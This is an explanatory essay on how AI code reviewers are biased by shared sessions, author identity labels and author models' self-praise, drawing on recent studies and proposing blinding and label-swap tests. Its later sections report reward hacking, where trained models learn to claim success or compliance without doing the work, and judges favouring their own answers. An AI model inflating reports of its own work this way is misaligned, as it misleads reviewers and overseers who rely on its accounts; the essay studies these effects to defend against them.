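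Song tested reviewing in a fresh session directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all. For example, a changed comparison made a function that counts business days exclude Sundays but not Saturdays. The same model reviewed every artefact three times under each of four conditions.

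| Condition | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-context review | The artefact, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| Single self-review | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Subagent review | The artefact and the original request, in a fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Repeated self-review | The full history and its own first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 31.9% |

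The first version of the paper reported that cross-context review beat all three alternatives. Song later audited the data and corrected the claim. The original tests had used only the first of the three runs, the only one in which cross-context review ranked first. In one run of the single self-review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced them, and excluded the run.

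After the correction, a review in a fresh session is still significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its 1.5-point lead over a *single* self-review is no longer significant, because a gap at least that large would arise about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good (p = 0.26). Its lead over the subagent is also uncertain (p = 0.057). All three differences would have been significant if the doubtful run had been included.

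Even the surviving result doesn't isolate the session's effect. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, which could have helped or hurt the fresh ones. The cross-context reviewer also didn't see the original request, and whether a reviewer should see it is a separate question.

All four scores are low, and each condition missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The automatic matching may explain some of this. Song explains in a follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), that a finding needs two points to count as a match. It gets three for naming the exact line or one for coming within five lines of it, up to four for shared keywords, and one for the right type of error. A comment on the right line can therefore count even if it describes the wrong problem. A correct comment on a defect that nobody planted counts as a false alarm, and English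 comments lose points when the keywords are Korean. Song did not check the matches by hand.

### Anchoring and long sessions

Apart from ownership, a session's history can affect a review through the failed attempts and mistaken reasoning it contains, which can bias later reasoning towards the same error. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to information that came first.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions and told them to check these before solving the problem themselves. Accuracy was typically 10–20% lower than when the models saw no earlier solution. On a test of reasoning about code, one wrong solution lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 76% to 55% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 89% to 81%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which took only the maths tests, lost at most about six points.

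Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of the models' calculations in a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24. The models did not simply copy the wrong draft, but their new solutions resembled it more closely than solutions from a clean start did. On most tasks, accuracy still fell when the models were explicitly told that the draft was wrong. An instruction to ignore the earlier reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for leaving it out.

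A reviewer in a fresh session doesn't see the sentence "A timeout means the payment did not go through" or any abandoned attempts based on it, but still sees the refund patch, which rests on the same assumption. The drafts in *Contextual Drag* could come from a model other than the one under test, so a wrong patch may well anchor any reviewer who reads it.

Song also cites earlier findings that models make less use of material in the middle of a long input and become less accurate as inputs grow. A long session can also narrow an agent's focus to one part of the work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a GPT-6.1 Sol agent that was reproducing an existing program. After more than eight hours, it kept checking syntax highlighting, although only one of the 173 failing tests concerned that feature, and it passed no additional tests in the next hour. Two fresh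 sessions that started from the same code checked many more features and passed additional tests within half an hour. This result comes from one resumed session on one task, and on two other tasks the continued session kept improving. The agents were also writing code rather than reviewing it, but a reviewer with such a narrow focus might never reach the refund key.

### Keeping the session fresh

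A separate reviewer process is only fresh if it starts without the author's history. Kleene, a review tool at the company GA technologies, follows this rule. According to *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), it launches three types of reviewer agents without giving them the coordinating agent's conversation.

A fresh session can still inherit assumptions from the old one. If the model that wrote the code also writes the reviewer's instructions, it may include its own account of the change, such as "check the retry fix, which is safe because the provider did not pay". A summary of the old session or a shared memory file can carry the same assumption. It is safer for an ordinary program to assemble the review package from the repository and the task.

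The reviewer's own session also stops being fresh after one round, because its first verdict is still in the context when it reviews the author model's revised patch. Song's weak results for repeated self-review are a reason to start a new session for each round. The team can keep a separate list of open findings so that they are not lost between sessions.

### What remains when the weights are the same

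A fresh session removes the earlier reasoning, the long history and the cue that the patch is the reviewer's own. The model keeps its knowledge, misconceptions and taste in code. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song measured the overlap between the planted errors that two reviews found, dividing the number both found by the number either found. A fresh-session review and a same-session review by the same model overlapped by 59.9% on average. Two fresh-session reviews overlapped by 52.2%, and two same-session reviews by 61.8%. Changing the session therefore had no clear effect on *which* errors the model found.

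Changing the model made more difference. Cross-context reviews by Claude overlapped by 46.1% with GPT-5.4's reviews and by 36.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash's, although overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds. In the first run, two cross-context reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

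A model can still improve code by reviewing its own drafts. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a reviewer only a contest problem and a draft solution, and had it return a final program without running any code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, the share of problems solved rose from 71.6% to 84.5%, with 21 programs fixed and six broken. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed three of its own programs and broke three, so its share stayed at 91.4%. The experiment had no same-session reviews, and part of GPT-5.5's gain may come from a second attempt at the problem. Review by a different model did not always help either, as GPT-5.5's reviews lowered the share for Claude's drafts to 82.8%.

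Fresh reviewers are far too confident on larger tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had separate agents assess patches that the same underlying model had written for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The reviewers could explore the code but not run it.

| Model | Average estimate that the patch works | Patches that worked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
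| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These AUROCs are close to chance and far below the 0.99 that *Self-Attribution Bias* reports for new contexts. The tasks and models differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but 0.99 is not a safe estimate of what a fresh session usually achieves. Agents that saw only the task and the code base, before any patch existed, predicted success slightly better than agents that had read the patch. The differences were too small to be conclusive, but they fit the idea that a plausible patch anchors its reviewer.

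Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate helped somewhat. Across the three models, the share of failing patches that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. But the instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for working and failing patches about equally, so that model became no better at telling them apart. The reviewers also overrated patches from other model families, so favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence.

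The problem persists in newer models. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, to accept or reject finished code without knowing who had written it. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. In a related experiment, ten coding agents worked through chains of 20 requests, handling each request in a fresh conversation and building on the code from the previous one. They completed 51% of the chains on average. The figure rose to 59% when hidden tests checked the work on each request and an agent whose work failed was told only that it had failed and given one chance to repair it. This feedback did not depend on the agent's own judgement.

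## Hiding who or what wrote the patch

A reviewer in a fresh session doesn't see the conversation in which the author model wrote the code, but the patch can still contain the author's name. A blinding step is a program that removes or replaces such names in the copy the reviewer sees. Blinding helps only if seeing the name would change the reviewer's verdict, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

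### Where a patch names its origin

Git, the program most projects use to record changes, stores a name and e-mail address with every commit. Coding agents and hosting sites add other identifying marks. A blinding step could treat these in the refund patch as follows.

| Place | Example | Blinding step |
|---|---|---|
| Author and committer fields | `refund-bot` | Drop |
| Sign-off and review trailers | `Signed-off-by:` and a developer's name | Drop |
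| Co-author and assistance trailers | `Co-authored-by:` and the agent's name | Drop |
| Account that opened the pull request | A bot account | Replace with "author" |
| Branch name | `claude/fix-refund-retry` | Replace with `change-1` |
| Comment in the code | `# Generated by Codex` | Replace the name, keep the line |
| Link to the agent's session | An address in the description | Drop |
| Reference to an earlier commit | `Fixes:` and the commit's number | Keep |
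| Names the code itself uses | A list of people who may approve refunds | Replace each name with the same pseudonym everywhere |

Comments that name the author model are awkward to remove because they are part of the code under review. Deleting one shifts the line numbers in the reviewer's findings and may change how tools treat the file, since some skip files with a "generated" comment. Replacing only the name avoids both problems. A session link is worse than a name because a reviewer that can open it can also read the author model's reasoning.

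A reviewer with access to the repository can find the author's name even if the review package omits it, because `git log` prints the author of every commit. The blinding step should therefore apply the patch to the reviewer's copy without committing it, or commit it under a neutral name.

### Sashiko's proposed option

Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, in March 2026. At that time, it used Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list (*Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*). In the project's own test, it found 53.6% of the bugs behind 1,000 recent fixes (*Sashiko* documentation, Linux Foundation). Human reviewers had missed all of the bugs in the test.

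Developers who write, test or approve a kernel patch add trailers with their names to its commit message. In June, Fuad Tabba of Google proposed a setting called `anonymize_authors`, on by default, in the pull request *anonymize author identity, calibrate severity, surface subprocess errors* (ftabba, 2026). Tabba said that in separate tests, models had deferred to well-known maintainers and analysed the same patch less critically under their names than under a lesser-known contributor's. The pull request includes no figures from those tests.

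The setting would remove the author field, any e-mail addresses in the commit message, and eleven kinds of identity line, such as `Signed-off-by`, `Reviewed-by` and `Cc`. It would keep `Fixes:` trailers, which the model needs to trace the history of the code. Everything from the start of the diff onward would stay the same, byte for byte. The setting would change only the copy made for the model, so names would remain in the stored patch, the e-mail routing and the public review report.

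Tabba designed the option to hide people's reputations, and it would do less to hide an AI author. The list of trailers it hides doesn't include `Assisted-by`, which Tabba's own commits use to credit Gemini 3.1 Pro. A patch sent to a Gemini reviewer would therefore still show that a Gemini model had helped to write it. To hide that, the list would need to include every trailer that can name a model or agent.

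Gushchin was not convinced that softer reviews for major contributors were a problem unless they made Sashiko miss real bugs. He suggested testing whether Sashiko found more bugs in benchmark patches by prominent developers when the names were hidden. Without such evidence, he feared the change would only make the tool more annoying for its main users. Tabba agreed to drop the option, and the documentation for the later version 0.2.5 doesn't mention it.

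### What identity labels do to AI judgements

The effect of labels is easier to measure in multi-agent debate, where several models answer a question, read each other's answers and may revise their own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran debates between five copies of the same model. Each copy saw its own previous answer, labelled as its own, and one answer labelled as another agent's. In the anonymous version, the two answers appeared in random order, labelled only with numbers.

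When the two answers differed, Choi and colleagues recorded how often the agent switched to its peer's answer (conformity) and how often it repeated its own (obstinacy). They modelled these rates as

conformity = (b_peer + w_peer) / total

obstinacy = (b_self + w_self) / total

Here b is the agent's prior belief in each answer, and w is the weight it gives to an answer because of who supposedly wrote it. The total is the sum of both weights and the agent's beliefs in all possible answers. Suppose an agent has a belief of 3 in its own answer, 2 in its peer's and 1 in all the others combined, and gives its own label a weight of 1 and its peer's a weight of 3. The total is 10, so it switches 50% of the time and stays 40% of the time, even though it believes its own answer more. If both weights were 2, it would switch 40% of the time and stay 50% of the time.

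Because all the agents were copies of one model, neither answer deserved more trust on average. Yet with the labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19.2%. Without the labels, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%. The labels made agents favour the peer's answer more in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. The clearest exception was Mistral 7B on school mathematics, where the labels made the model favour its own answers.

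Hiding the labels also reduced harmful changes of answer more than helpful ones. In the medical test, Qwen agents switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but from a wrong answer to a peer's right one only 14.9% less often. Even so, hiding the labels left the accuracy of the debates largely unchanged across the tests. Choi and colleagues explain that anonymity removes a bias without adding evidence about which answer is right. In their model, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer does not change from one round to the next. Blinding a code reviewer could likewise make it less deferential without helping it find more bugs.

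Each agent in the debates has a rival answer to give up, while a code reviewer usually has only the patch. In tests without a rival answer, merely stating who wrote the text swayed judges of other kinds of writing, but it had little effect on the ratings of patches in *Self-Attribution Bias*, which is closer to code review. Unlike the name of a famous maintainer or a strong model, though, "you wrote this" carries no information about skill. Tabba's tests of such names on code are suggestive but reported in too little detail to settle the question.

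### When the patch gives its author away

Even if an author's name affects a review, removing it works only when the reviewer can't infer it. In the discussion of Tabba's proposal, another contributor removed every reference to the author from a patch by Christoph Hellwig, a prominent kernel developer, and asked Gemini Flash 3.5 who had written it. The model named Hellwig, citing the patch's aim of keeping graphics drivers out of the kernel's memory management, his recent work in that area, the blunt phrase "shmem abuses in drm" and two typos.

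These clues came from the purpose of the change and the wording of the message, so a program that tidied the code would not have hidden them. One correct guess about a very prolific developer is weak evidence of how often a model would guess correctly. Tabba replied that short commits are harder to attribute and that a model would have to actively try to identify the author. A reviewer told to look for bugs may never try.

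When a model wrote the patch, the more relevant case is a reviewer that recognises its own work or that of a related model. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested whether a judge favours its own answer less when that answer is disguised. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and gave reasons, then judged pairs of answers that included one of their own. In the important cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, judges that recognised an answer as their own were also more likely to prefer it (correlation 0.63).

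The lightest disguise was to replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made every judge modestly more accurate in these cases. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Chose the right answer over its own wrong one | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

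Thirty human annotators saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The new words changed a judge's preferences more when the altered answer was its own than when it came from another model, which supports the idea that the disguise worked by hiding authorship. However, when Mahbub and Feng included the cases where the judge's own answer was right, three of the nine judges had become slightly less accurate overall, with DeepSeek-V3 losing the most, at 2.8 points.

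Mahbub and Feng also tried a more thorough disguise, in which each judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judges recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own mistakes more, although Mahbub and Feng had expected self-preference to fall further. A judge could still tell the answers apart by what they claimed, and it chose the claim it agreed with. Mahbub and Feng conclude that no disguise can remove self-preference completely, because a judge would have to disregard its own assessment of what is correct.

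### Disguising code

Mahbub and Feng also tried disguising the judge's own code on short Python exercises. A third model rewrote the judge's faulty program in another style, for example by turning a loop into a single expression, but left the comments unchanged. The table shows the results with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. "Recognised" is how often the judge correctly identified its own program.

| Author of the correct program | Right verdicts, original | Right verdicts, restyled | Recognised, original | Recognised, restyled |
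|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14% | 36% | 36% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23% | 55% | 14% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 50% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 67% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 13% | 13% | 33% | 20% |

Restyling improved Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts against five of the six models. The other judge, Llama-3.1-70B, improved against three and stayed level against the rest. Mahbub and Feng attribute the gains to weaker self-recognition, but the figures for Llama-3.3-70B don't fit that explanation well. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, its correct verdicts more than doubled while recognition hardly changed. Against Phi-3.5 Mini, recognition fell most, but the verdicts didn't improve. Restyling may have removed a style the judge found familiar, even if it never identified the program as its own, or it may have made the bug easier to see. The samples also appear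 small, since the percentages are consistent with about 40 programs or fewer per comparison.

The same table suggests that models are poor at recognising their own short programs. Llama-3.1-70B did better than Llama-3.3-70B, but its rates also ranged widely, from 26% to 68% depending on the other model. Code that a model fails to recognise as its own may still be identifiable, because a trained classifier can pick up regularities that the model can't report, as Li and colleagues' classifier did with their student models' answers.

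Restyling is also risky as a routine step in code review, because the reviewer has to judge the exact lines the team will merge, and a rewritten patch is a different program. In Mahbub and Feng's experiment, 2% of the rewritten programs gave different test results, and the researchers discarded them. Tests might not catch such a change in the refund patch. If the rewriting model moved the key above the loop, the author model's test would still pass, and the reviewer would approve a correct program while the team merged the faulty one. An automatic formatter is safer because the team can run it before the review and merge its output, though it only evens out the layout.

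### Anonymous authors at Google

Human code review has the same problem with inference. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and Cheng, 2022) found that the amount of pushback code authors received at Google varied with their gender, race or ethnicity, and age. Hiding the author's name is an obvious remedy, which *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2021) tested at Google. In early 2019, the researchers gave engineers a browser extension that removed the author's name from the company's review tool and its emails. 300 engineers reviewed 5,217 changes with the extension, while a control group still saw the names.

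After approving a change, the reviewers said whether they knew who had written it. Most ordinary reviews take place within a team, but in a "readability" review the system randomly assigns an engineer to check that the code follows Google's practices for a programming language.

| Reviewer's guess | Ordinary reviews | Readability reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76.6% | 4.6% |
| Too unsure to guess | 21.3% | 95.1% |
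| Wrong | 2.1% | 0.4% |

Reviewers most often identified the author from the part of the code base or the nature of the change (53%), followed by direct contact with the author (24%). An AI reviewer in a fresh session gets no messages from the author, but it still sees which code changed and how. If a single coding agent writes 90% of a company's patches and the reviewer's instructions include this fact, the reviewer can guess the author correctly nine times out of ten without reading any code.

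Anonymity did not significantly change the time reviewers spent, and the changes they approved were no more likely to need withdrawing later. At the end, 31% of reviewers thought anonymity had made their reviews fairer and 1% thought it had made them less fair. The experiment didn't measure whether bias actually fell.

Reviewers could reveal the author by pressing a button, and did so in fewer than 1% of the reports. One reviewer needed the name because the author was adding someone to the list of people responsible for a piece of code, and the extension showed that person only as "redacted". With consistent pseudonyms, reviewers could have seen whether authors were giving themselves permissions. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend keeping such a button and revealing the author as soon as the review ends.

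### Keeping the origin on record

The main objection to blinding is that a patch's origin matters. If the refund patch pays customers twice, the company needs to know who submitted it and which model wrote it, so that it can check the model's other patches. Trailers can also matter legally. In Sashiko's own code base, for example, contributors add a `Signed-off-by` line to certify that they wrote the code or have the right to submit it. The reviewer doesn't need to see the names for any of this, so the blinding step can give each patch a random number, store the original under that number and restore the names after the verdict.

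A stronger version of the objection is that the author's name is evidence about the code. Suppose a reviewer has the same vague suspicion about 80% of faulty patches and 10% of sound ones. If 2% of a veteran's patches are faulty, a suspicion about one of them is right 14% of the time (0.016/(0.016 + 0.098)). If 10% of a newcomer's patches are faulty, the figure is 47% (0.08/(0.08 + 0.09)). A reviewer could reasonably report the suspicion about the newcomer's patch and drop the one about the veteran's, which gives some support to Gushchin's tolerance of softer reviews.

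But models may not use such evidence well. Choi and colleagues gave agents roles in a debate on medical questions. When an agent disagreed with a peer, it adopted the peer's answer 52% of the time if the peer had the role of doctor and 64% of the time if it had the role of general assistant. The two roles were about equally accurate on their own, so the agents had little reason to favor either.

The team can use the author's record outside the review. Before the review, they can use it to decide how many reviewers a patch gets, which model families the reviewers come from, and whether a person must approve the patch. Afterwards, they can use it to decide which doubtful findings deserve a second check. This way, the reviewer has to support each suspicion with evidence from the code, and a program or a person applies the author's record once, using a rule that others can inspect.

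That requires a reliable record, and trailers alone don't provide one. In October, the Linux kernel dropped its requirement to tag AI-assisted patches, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). Where such tags are optional, a patch without one may still come from a model. A team can identify its own agents' patches from the logs that the same-family check already requires, but the origin of outside contributions will often remain unknown.

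### A label-swap test

A team can find out whether names affect its reviewer by changing the names and nothing else.

1. The team collects patches with known defects, along with a set of sound patches.
2. A program makes several copies of each review package. The copies differ only in the author they name, such as a model from the reviewer's family, an unrelated model, a respected developer or nobody. The names appear where they would in normal use, in trailers and account names.
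3. The reviewer judges each copy in a fresh session, without learning that it is a test.
4. The team compares the verdicts on copies of the same patch.

Suppose the reviewer misses 60 of 200 defects when the patch is attributed to a model from its own family, and 50 when it is attributed to an unrelated model. It misses 38 of them under both names, 22 only under the related model's name and 12 only under the unrelated model's name. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time, so the result is inconclusive. Doubling the sample to 400 with the same proportions would give a split of 44 to 24, and one at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Repeated runs also help because, according to Sashiko's documentation, a reviewer can find different bugs in the same input.

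The sound patches show whether blinding would increase false alarms. If a respected name makes the reviewer miss more defects but also raise fewer false alarms, the name is making it comment less overall, and hiding the name would bring back both the valid comments and the false alarms. This was Gushchin's worry about Sashiko's users. If the name increases the misses without reducing the false alarms, blinding is clearly worthwhile.

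Gushchin's own proposal is a simpler version that uses two copies of each patch. It hides the names on prominent developers' patches and counts the bugs found, which directly measures what blinding would change. Swapping several names also shows which of them has an effect.

A reviewer that gives the same results whichever name is on the patch may still be biased. All the copies contain the same code, so a reviewer that is lenient toward a familiar style will be lenient in each of them. The earlier test, which inserts the same bug into working code from related and unrelated models, can detect that leniency. If it does, hiding names more thoroughly won't help, and the team needs a reviewer from another model family.

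## Removing the author's praise and claims of success

Hiding the names on a patch does not remove the author model's own account of the work, including false claims such as "Refunds are now safe to retry". This account appears in the closing summary and the pull request description, but also in code comments, which are part of the diff and so reach even a reviewer that gets nothing else. Verifiers that read the whole trajectory, such as SWE-RM's, also receive the author model's reasoning. In later rounds, replies such as "Fixed in the latest commit" add new claims.

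### Four kinds of statement

Deleting the author's whole account would be simple, but it would also remove parts that help a reviewer. A longer account of the refund patch could contain four kinds of statement. *Praise* expresses approval and contains nothing to check. A *claim of success* states that the patch meets a requirement or has passed a test. Both count as self-praise. A *reason* explains a design choice. A *checkable fact* describes the code or the systems around it, and may turn out to be false.

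| Author model's statement | Kind | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "A clean, production-ready solution" | Praise | Delete |
| "Refunds are now safe to retry" | Claim of success | Delete |
| "All tests pass" | Claim of success | Replace with the log of an independent test run |
| "Only timeouts trigger a retry, because a declined refund stays declined" | Reason | Hold back until the reviewer has listed its findings |
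| "Each attempt gets a new key" | Checkable fact about the diff | Keep |
| "A timeout means the payment did not go through" | Checkable fact about the provider | Hold back, then have the reviewer check it |

The sentence about the new key is true and describes the bug exactly, so deleting it would make the review harder. The mistaken sentence about timeouts is more likely to help if the reviewer has to check it against the provider's documentation.

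A suggested procedure has five steps.

1. A small model labels each sentence of the account, and a program deletes the praise and the claims of success. Neither of them rewrites anything.
2. The program runs the tests on a clean copy of the code. The log it attaches gives the command, the version of the code and the number of tests that passed, failed or did not run. It also marks the tests that came with the patch.
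3. A reviewer in a fresh session lists its findings from the task, the diff, the surrounding code, the log and the facts about the diff.
4. Another fresh session receives those findings together with the reasons and assumptions. It checks each assumption, and drops a finding only if the code or the documentation supports the author's reason.
5. The program stores the original account with the patch.

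An accurate log can still make a reviewer too confident. All the tests for the refund patch pass, including the flawed one the author model wrote. Marking that test as part of the patch at least lets the reviewer know that it is not independent evidence.

Deleting claims of success loses little information if the author model makes them about nearly every patch. For example, if 10% of patches are faulty, and "All tests pass" accompanies 95% of the sound patches and 90% of the faulty ones, a patch with the claim has a 0.09/(0.09 + 0.855), or 9.5%, chance of being faulty. This is so close to 10% that the claim should hardly change a reviewer's opinion. A *missing* claim raises the chance to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.045), or 18%. A program can check for missing claims outside the review and, for example, request a second reviewer.

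### What two words do to a verdict

AI judges have reacted to such claims far more strongly than the information in them justifies. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected contest problems in five programming languages, with one correct and one faulty human-written solution per problem. They removed all comments, asked six models whether each program was correct, and then repeated the test with the comment "correct code" at the top. The table shows the Python results for four of the models.

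| Judge | Faulty programs accepted, no comment | Faulty programs accepted, with comment | Sound programs rejected, no comment | Sound programs rejected, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 20.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 35.8% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 51.0% | 16.7% |

The comment made every judge more likely to accept both sound and faulty code. Averaged over the two kinds, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 71.6%, but Claude's rose from 72.5% to 74.1% and Llama's from 66.3% to 70.7%, because Claude and Llama had been rejecting too much sound code.

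That is still a bad reason to leave the claims in. If 100 of 1,000 patches are faulty, Claude's rates imply that with the comment it would accept 15 more faulty patches and reject 167 fewer correct ones. A team might want that trade for some code, but it should adjust the reviewer's threshold to get it, so that the strictness of the review doesn't depend on how the author model words its comments.

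Among other superficial cues, a comment presenting the author as an expert changed these judges' accuracy on Python by at most about three percentage points. A comment presenting the author as a beginner affected some judges more. Claude's rejection rate for sound programs, for example, rose from 35.8% to 46.8%. Comments that described the wrong task increased rejections of sound code the most, with GPT-4o rejecting 39.5% of it instead of 15.3%. But such a comment is itself a defect, and a human reviewer would object to it too.

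Removing every comment would still leave other cues that can bias an AI reviewer. When Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with random strings of 24 letters, Gemini accepted as many faulty Python programs as it did when a comment called them "correct code". Adding unused functions also made Gemini more lenient, and the effect grew with the number of functions added.

These judges date from 2024 and the programs were short, so the percentages are a poor guide to current reviewers. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of code judges, includes conditions closer to an agent's summary. It adds either a long self-justifying note or a confident rationale with a subtle flaw to one of two candidates, without changing the code. A team can run the same test with summaries from its own author model.

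### Explanations that please models more than developers

A pull request description is mostly explanation, and models seem to value explanations more than developers do. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 AI judges with developers who had chosen between two AI responses during their own work. It used about 500 choices each from code completion, chat and requested edits.

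To explain the disagreements, the researchers listed qualities such as clarity and error handling, and had a model mark which response in each pair was better on each quality. They fitted one regression to the developers' choices and one to each judge's. A judge's bias towards a quality is β_J − β_H, where β_J is the quality's weight in the judge's regression and β_H is its weight in the developers' regression.

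In chat, judges gave too much weight to explanations of the code and too little to details specific to the developer's problem. They preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones. In code completion, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code worked and less to whether it was explicit and clear, which is harmless in a reviewer looking for bugs.

The best judges agreed with developers on only 56–68% of choices, where guessing would give 50%. These figures leave out choices that changed when the two responses swapped places. The developers' choices are an imperfect standard because they record preference rather than correctness, and because a majority of human annotators matched the original developer's choice only 67–83% of the time on a small sample. So the comparison gives reason to suspect that judges give long descriptions undeserved credit, but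 it can't show how many bugs reviewers miss as a result.

### Verifiers that read the agent's thoughts

An agent's reasoning contains the same claims as its summary, mixed with real evidence. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained verifiers to pick the best of 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. Some verifiers received the whole trajectory, which includes the agent's thoughts, its commands and their output, while others received less.

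| Verifier's input | Right verdicts on single attempts | Tasks solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, apparently without the thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts. They also examined a case in which the verifier wrongly approved a patch for the SymPy mathematics library. They looked at attention, an internal measure of how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. One of the two passages that received the most attention contained the words "The fix works". This is a single example, and high attention to a passage doesn't prove that it caused the verdict.

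The table supports a more limited conclusion, that most of the trajectory's benefit for choosing a patch came from records of what the agent did. Removing the thoughts lowered the verifier's tasks-solved score by 1.4 points, and removing the commands and their output as well lowered it by another 3.8. For verdicts on single attempts, the thoughts mattered more. They can contain honest evidence, such as a remark that the agent could not reproduce the bug, so reading them doesn't necessarily mislead a verifier.

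Jain and colleagues kept the coding agent's thoughts and added tests written by a separate agent. Using only the tests solved 43.7% of the tasks, using only the verifier solved 42.8%, and using both solved 51.0%. Test results don't depend on how confidently the coding agent describes its work, so the tests corrected some of the verifier's errors.

### Why training makes self-praise grow

When a judge's scores are the reward in reinforcement learning, any sentence that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it is true. In one widely used method, the author model attempts a task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

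Suppose the author model makes four attempts at the refund task, all with the misplaced key. Two end with "Refunds are now safe to retry" and score 0.8, while the other two score 0.6. The average is 0.7, so training makes attempts like the first two more likely (+0.1) and attempts like the other two less likely (−0.1), although all four would pay some customers twice. Moving the key might raise the score just as much, but that requires working out what happens after a timeout, whereas the sentence can be added to any patch. Once every attempt includes the sentence, comparisons within the group neither reward nor discourage it, and all the scores stay inflated.

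Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed this growth on science questions in *OPD Before RL*. They trained a small Qwen model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with the grading criteria in view, then used reinforcement learning to train it on a judge's scores. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. On a task that asked for a physics derivation, one answer consisted only of claims that it contained the full derivation and met the criteria. It received a perfect score, while another model's answer with actual formulas received 0.648.

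The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction to give no credit for claims alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so each flagged answer lost about 0.57 on average.

The growth could be avoided. Another copy of the small model wrote its own answers in the first stage and learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions on them. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the imitated answers already contained some claims of compliance, which the judge's rewards then reinforced. In a further run, they stopped telling the larger model to maximise its score when writing the examples. The small model then learned a different trick, producing outlines that earned credit without the required content.

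Developers were writing rules against self-praise by 2025. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI model that ranks its own answers to open-ended requests during training. One rule, "Explicit Justification", penalises any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request, but allows sentences that only describe its content. For instructions with strict requirements, another check looks for answers that claim compliance without achieving it. For software engineering tasks, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with executable tests, whose results do not depend on what the model writes about its patch.

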